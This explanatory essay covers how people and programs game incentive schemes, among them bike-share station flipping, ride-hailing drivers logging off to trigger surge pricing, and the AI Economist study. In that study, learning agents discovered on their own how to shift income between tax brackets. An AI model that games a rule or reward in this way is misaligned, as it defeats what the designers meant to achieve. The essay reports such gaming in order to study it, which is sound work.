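A program can do this by treating the scheme as a network of points and arrows. Each point is a state, such as "no bikes at West, three at East", and each arrow is a trip, labelled with its reward minus the rider's effort. Standard methods such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm then find any loop whose labels add up to more than zero. The same methods can find a series of currency exchanges that ends with more money than it began with.

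In the earlier example, two three-dock stations have three bikes between them. Consider the version where scores are always current but harmful trips cost nothing. If each trip takes effort worth 20 cents, moving all three bikes over and back earns $2 for six trips, or 80 cents after effort. The search would find a more profitable scheme, in which a rider brings one bike to West for $1 when it is empty, rides it back for nothing, and repeats. This earns 60 cents after effort every two trips and doesn't need a crew.

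If there is no profitable loop, the same methods can prove it. They assign each state a number so that no trip's reward, minus the effort it takes, exceeds the increase in that number from the trip's starting state to its ending state. These numbers serve the same purpose as the potentials in the bicycle example.

The proof holds only if the map's states record everything that determines the reward. If they record only where the bikes are now, the search will miss flipping while scores are frozen, because the reward then depends on where the bikes were at the last update. Suppose two stations share 80 bikes and each has room for all of them. Recording the current count, the count at the last update and the minute within a 15-minute cycle gives about 98,000 states. A third station raises this to about 165 million. A whole city would have too many states to search, so the company would have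 to check small groups of neighbouring stations, which is also where loops take riders the least effort.

### Simulated workers who learned to avoid tax

When there are too many states to list, a company can let simulated people learn by trial and error, with the reward as their only goal. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this with income tax in *The AI Economist*.

In their simulated economy, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. They differ in skill, so a house that earns one worker 10 coins can earn another 30. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a planner, which is also a learning program, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Each worker learns to get the most after-tax income for the least labour, and the planner learns to raise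 a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by total income.

The high-earning workers learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. They shifted work between years so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. This can lower their total tax when rates do not rise steadily with income. On average, the planner's rates were highest between 39 and 160 coins and lower just above that. The table uses simpler, made-up rates to show the effect on a worker who earns 320 coins over two years.

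| Tax rates | Total tax on 160 coins each year | Total tax on 40 coins one year and 280 the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10% up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160, 10% above | 128 | 80 |
| 10% up to 40 coins, 30% from 40 to 160, 50% above | 80 | 104 |

When tax rates only rise with income, as in the second row, uneven income never lowers the tax bill. Zheng and colleagues saw no such shifting under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise steadily. The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), also found workers varying their income to avoid tax.

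Despite the gaming, the planner's taxes with four workers scored over 8% better on one measure of welfare and over 12% better on another than taxes from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. They also beat the federal schedule, which nobody gamed in this way. A rule that people game can therefore do more good than one they don't, provided its designer has allowed for the gaming.

Training the workers under highly random taxes first helped, because they learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to optimize its own. A planner that learned from workers who had not yet adapted would have made the same mistake as a bike-share company that tests live scores on trips people took when scores were fixed.

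The simulation also shows how estimates from ordinary records can understate people's response to taxes. Saez's formula uses elasticity, a measure of how strongly income reacts to tax rates. A typical statistical estimate from the simulated records was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the workers' effects on one another. For instance, a highly taxed builder buys less wood, which lowers the income of the people who gather it.

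### What simulations miss

Each simulated worker has 50 possible actions: four moves, 44 kinds of buy or sell order, building a house, and doing nothing. Workers cannot hide income or leave the country, so training cannot reveal those responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on people responding only through the modelled actions. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

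Likewise, a ride-hailing simulation can't show drivers logging off if it doesn't let them go offline. The simulation with language-model drivers also had this weakness. But letting drivers log off may not be enough. In the two-driver game with 1.5 customers and a $10 maximum surge, a simulated driver who tries logging off alone earns less and learns not to do it again. The test would show no problem, even though two drivers who can talk to each other would double their earnings by logging off together.

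A company can test for coordinated gaming by simulating one player who controls several drivers and keeps their combined earnings. It still has to guess how many drivers could act together, and at Reagan National Airport more than a hundred gathered in the car park. It also has to decide which actions the simulated drivers can take, and a designer would probably not have thought to include hanging a phone in a tree, as Amazon's drivers did.

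### Trying a scheme on part of a city

A trial with real people can reveal tactics that the company didn't think of. The company can introduce a scheme in randomly chosen places and compare them with places where nothing has changed. It should compare the result it wants, not just the behavior it pays for. In a bike-share system, if rewarded trips rise by 30% but just as many people can't find a bike, the extra trips aren't making bikes easier to find.

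A company testing a new reward can choose either members or groups of stations at random, and the choice affects how much gaming the trial detects. Lyft said that fewer than 10 riders, out of tens of thousands in the scheme, had flipped stations. If there are ten potential flippers, a trial that offers the reward to a random 5% of members has a 9% chance of including at least two of them, and will almost certainly not include a crew of seven. If the company changes the reward at randomly chosen groups of stations, every member can try to exploit it. But a crew can then concentrate on those stations, which makes gaming look more common than it would be if the same crew could work across the whole city.

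A short trial also gives people little time to learn how to game the incentives. Motivate introduced live scores in 2017, but riders can date flipping only to some time before the pandemic, so nobody knows whether a three-month trial would have revealed it.

### Monitoring, caps and bans

After the story about the flippers appeared, Schneier suggested that Lyft could detect them in its data and ban them. He wrote that keeping false positives low "feels straightforward". Some patterns are easy to spot, such as an account that earns points for taking bikes from one station to another and then for bringing them back within the hour. But a crew can divide the work, with half its members riding only east and walking back, and the other half riding only west. Each account then shows only trips that earned points for relieving a shortage. To catch the crew, Lyft would have to combine the records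 of everyone riding between the two stations, some of whom may be commuters with no connection to the crew.

A cap on daily rewards limits the loss even from tactics nobody has noticed, but it can fail to affect the people it is aimed at. NS143, the rider at the top of the leaderboard, averaged almost 1,080 points a day in September 2024. A daily cap of 500 points would have cut that by more than half. Epperson, who did flip stations, reported earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month, or about 170 to 330 points a day, so the cap would not have reduced his earnings on an average day.

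Warnings and bans leave the reward in place. Suppose flipping earns a rider an extra $50 a day, and losing the account would cost $2,000 in future rewards. The rider gains by flipping as long as the daily chance of a ban is below 2.5%. This may be why the flipping seemed to resume within weeks of Lyft's warning. Banning one rider also doesn't stop others from flipping for the same reward, and Lyft loses someone who may do useful work on other days. Changing the pay rule affects everyone at once, and the company doesn't have to decide who meant to game it.

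### Drivers who lose their accounts

For many ride-hailing drivers, losing an account means losing most of their income. The published figures cover removals for all reasons and don't separate out those for gaming surge pricing. But they do show how hard it is to tell whether a platform has removed the right people.

From July 2021 to January 2023, rideshare drivers in Seattle could challenge a deactivation through a centre that their union ran. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) reviewed 1,420 cases and found that about 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The median suspension for drivers who returned was 111 days. A driver who usually makes $150 a day, five days a week, would lose about $12,000 in that time.

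*FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool for estimating such losses, describes the 80% as the share of decisions that platforms overturn on appeal. An overturned decision was not necessarily a mistake. More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original document, and a platform can rightly suspend a driver over an expired licence and reinstate the driver once it is renewed. Lyft also objected that the study ignored drivers who had used other ways to ask for a review.

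The study also found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. Schwartz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that platforms more often removed drivers of colour over problems that could be resolved.

In Chicago, by contrast, fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 removed drivers were reinstated, according to Walk-Morris (2026), *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*. The Seattle figure covers drivers who had union support, while Chicago's covers all removed drivers, including those who never appealed, so the lower rate does not mean that Chicago's removals were more accurate.

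Accusations of providing false information or documents accounted for just under 20% of Chicago's driver removals in 2024 and more than 41% in 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026). The city's data do not separate valid accusations from mistaken ones. Walk-Morris describes the case of Gregory Hardin, who said Uber flagged his account for being logged in on another device, then removed him two weeks after he had bought a new phone. A check like this can catch people who rent out their accounts, but it can also catch honest drivers who replace their phones.

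In New York, a legal advocacy group and a drivers' organization disagree about whether appeals work. The group surveyed drivers who had lost their accounts, and 95% of the 154 who had appealed to get back on Uber said they had failed, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Independent Drivers Guild replied that its process had reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Both figures may be accurate, because a survey of removed drivers can easily miss those who are back at work, and the Guild counts only cases it took on. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, Uber said that fewer than 2% of its drivers in the city permanently lost their accounts in the first half of 2025, largely because of fraud and safety incidents.

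Some governments now require platforms to justify removing workers. Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards) usually requires platforms to give workers notice, the records behind the decision and a way to challenge it. The city can enforce only the law's procedural duties until the end of May 2027. In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to let Uber and Instacart block the law. New York City faces similar lawsuits. In June 2026, Uber and Lyft argued that the city's law on removing drivers would make them keep bad drivers who endanger the public, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). By November, Uber, Instacart and Amazon were suing over a law requiring platforms to be more open about removals, according to Lebowitz's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By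 Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026).

A driver in Hardin's position can't explain the new phone without knowing that the phone was the problem, although gamers who see the evidence also learn what the platform can detect. Smaller penalties would make mistakes on either side less harmful. A platform that suspects a log-off could withhold the disputed surge, perhaps $10, until someone has reviewed the case, and remove drivers only for repeated or dangerous conduct.

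### Who pays when people game a rule

Some people think flippers deserve a ban even if it is hard to enforce. Citi Bike members were paying $220 a year for a service that flipping could disrupt. On the message board, one user wanted flippers to lose their memberships, and others called them parasitic. One flipper didn't consider it cheating and told Maag, "If Lyft wants something else, they can change the algorithm."

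Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher who studies algorithms and ethics, defended the flippers in the same article, as long as the argument did not lead to intimidation. In his view, technology companies have used algorithms that serve their own interests to gain power over workers, and the flippers had won a little of it back. Lyft gives paid holidays and health insurance to the roughly 1,000 employees who move bikes and do basic maintenance. Bike Angels do some of the same work without these benefits.

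This defence is most convincing for the money that came from Lyft, which wrote the rule and, according to several riders, tolerated flipping for years. But other people lost out too. Members who found no bike at Broadway lost little, since they could usually walk a block to get one. Other Bike Angels may have lost more. Lyft later cut the value of points for everyone, by a quarter according to Person and by half according to Now I Know's *The Loophole That Gets You Paid for Riding a Bike*. If flipping contributed to that decision, fewer than ten people gained at the expense of tens of thousands who did the same work without benefits.

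Research on Uber drivers explains why people resist algorithms, but not whether they should. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) uses interviews and forum posts to describe how drivers regain autonomy by guessing at the rules, resisting them, switching and gaming. In Warwick Business School's *Algorithmic management learning from Uber's woes*, Mareike Möhlmann summarizes her research with Lior Zalmanson, Ola Henfridsson and Robert Gregory. Drivers felt watched, isolated and unable to find out how Uber calculated their pay, and some responded with mass log-offs. Möhlmann considers this harmful to the business and recommends involving workers in designing the system.

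Drivers' tactics for regaining control harm different people. Sophos News' *Uber drivers game the system* reports that some drivers avoided UberPOOL, a service in which strangers share a car, by accepting one passenger and then logging off. The first passenger gets a private ride at the price of a shared one, while Uber loses a second fare and somebody else waits longer. When drivers log off to cause a surge, passengers pay higher fares. The drivers at Reagan National complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of the fare. If Uber took the same share of the surge, it would have received $3.50 to $4 of every extra $10.

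In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate without changing what the algorithm is meant to measure, as when someone puts a fitness tracker on a dog. The definition covers lies as well as actions. They write that gaming gives people some control over how others judge them and can be a form of protest, but that it also makes decisions less accurate, wastes effort on both sides and leaves people who don't game to subsidize those who do.

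They expect wealthier and better-educated people to gain the most, because gaming takes information, time and money. They also suspect that people call it cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the rich do. The cases described earlier only partly fit these expectations. Rumford's paper mill had consultants and made $2.84 million from its baseline, far more than any flipper, but regulators called it fraud. The University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* reports research finding that platform workers who lose autonomy do not automatically resist. They also need some means of resisting, such as an understanding of the algorithm or another platform to work for.

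Bambauer and Zarsky compare some gaming to gleaning, the biblical right of the poor to gather crops that a farmer has dropped. They argue that a rule nobody can bend may deny people a surplus they could take with almost no loss to others. The comparison fits Person, who looked for neighbouring stations that were already out of balance and rode bikes between them. It fits the flippers less well, because they took bikes that other members could have used.

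The drivers at Reagan National could still argue that they made passengers pay more because they had no better way to get a raise. The strength of that argument depends partly on whether they could have bargained openly.

### When contractors agree on a price

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices. Employees who form a union are exempt, but platforms treat drivers as contractors, who are legally separate businesses. An agreement among couriers to refuse orders under $7 can therefore look like a cartel.

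Courts have ruled both ways on whether contractors can jointly refuse work to get higher pay. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. But in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for the pay offered. It held that the labour exemption could cover them even if they were contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. Drivers could rely on this ruling, though a platform might reply that drivers supply a car as well as their labour.

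States can offer firmer protection because federal antitrust law does not apply to an arrangement that a state has clearly authorized and actively supervises. In 2018 an appeals court found that Seattle's attempt to let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively did not meet this test. Massachusetts and California have since passed state laws. Walk-Morris reports that Illinois followed in August 2026 with a law that allows drivers to unionize.

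In 2026 the answer in the United States therefore depends on where drivers work and how they coordinate. The state laws set up a formal bargaining process for ride-hailing drivers. They do not cover DoorDash couriers, and they do not clearly protect drivers who log off together to raise the fare. In the European Union, 2022 guidelines say that competition law does not stop self-employed people from bargaining together with the platforms they work through. The guidelines also cover the coordination needed for such bargaining, but a secret log-off is not a step towards an agreement. Flippers face less risk under competition law anywhere, because they work as a team without agreeing on a price or withholding their work.

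Platforms also have a reason not to sue drivers for price-fixing. If drivers are separate businesses, an app that sets all their fares may be fixing prices itself. A passenger made this argument in a lawsuit against Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, and in 2016 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. It later went to arbitration, where Uber won.
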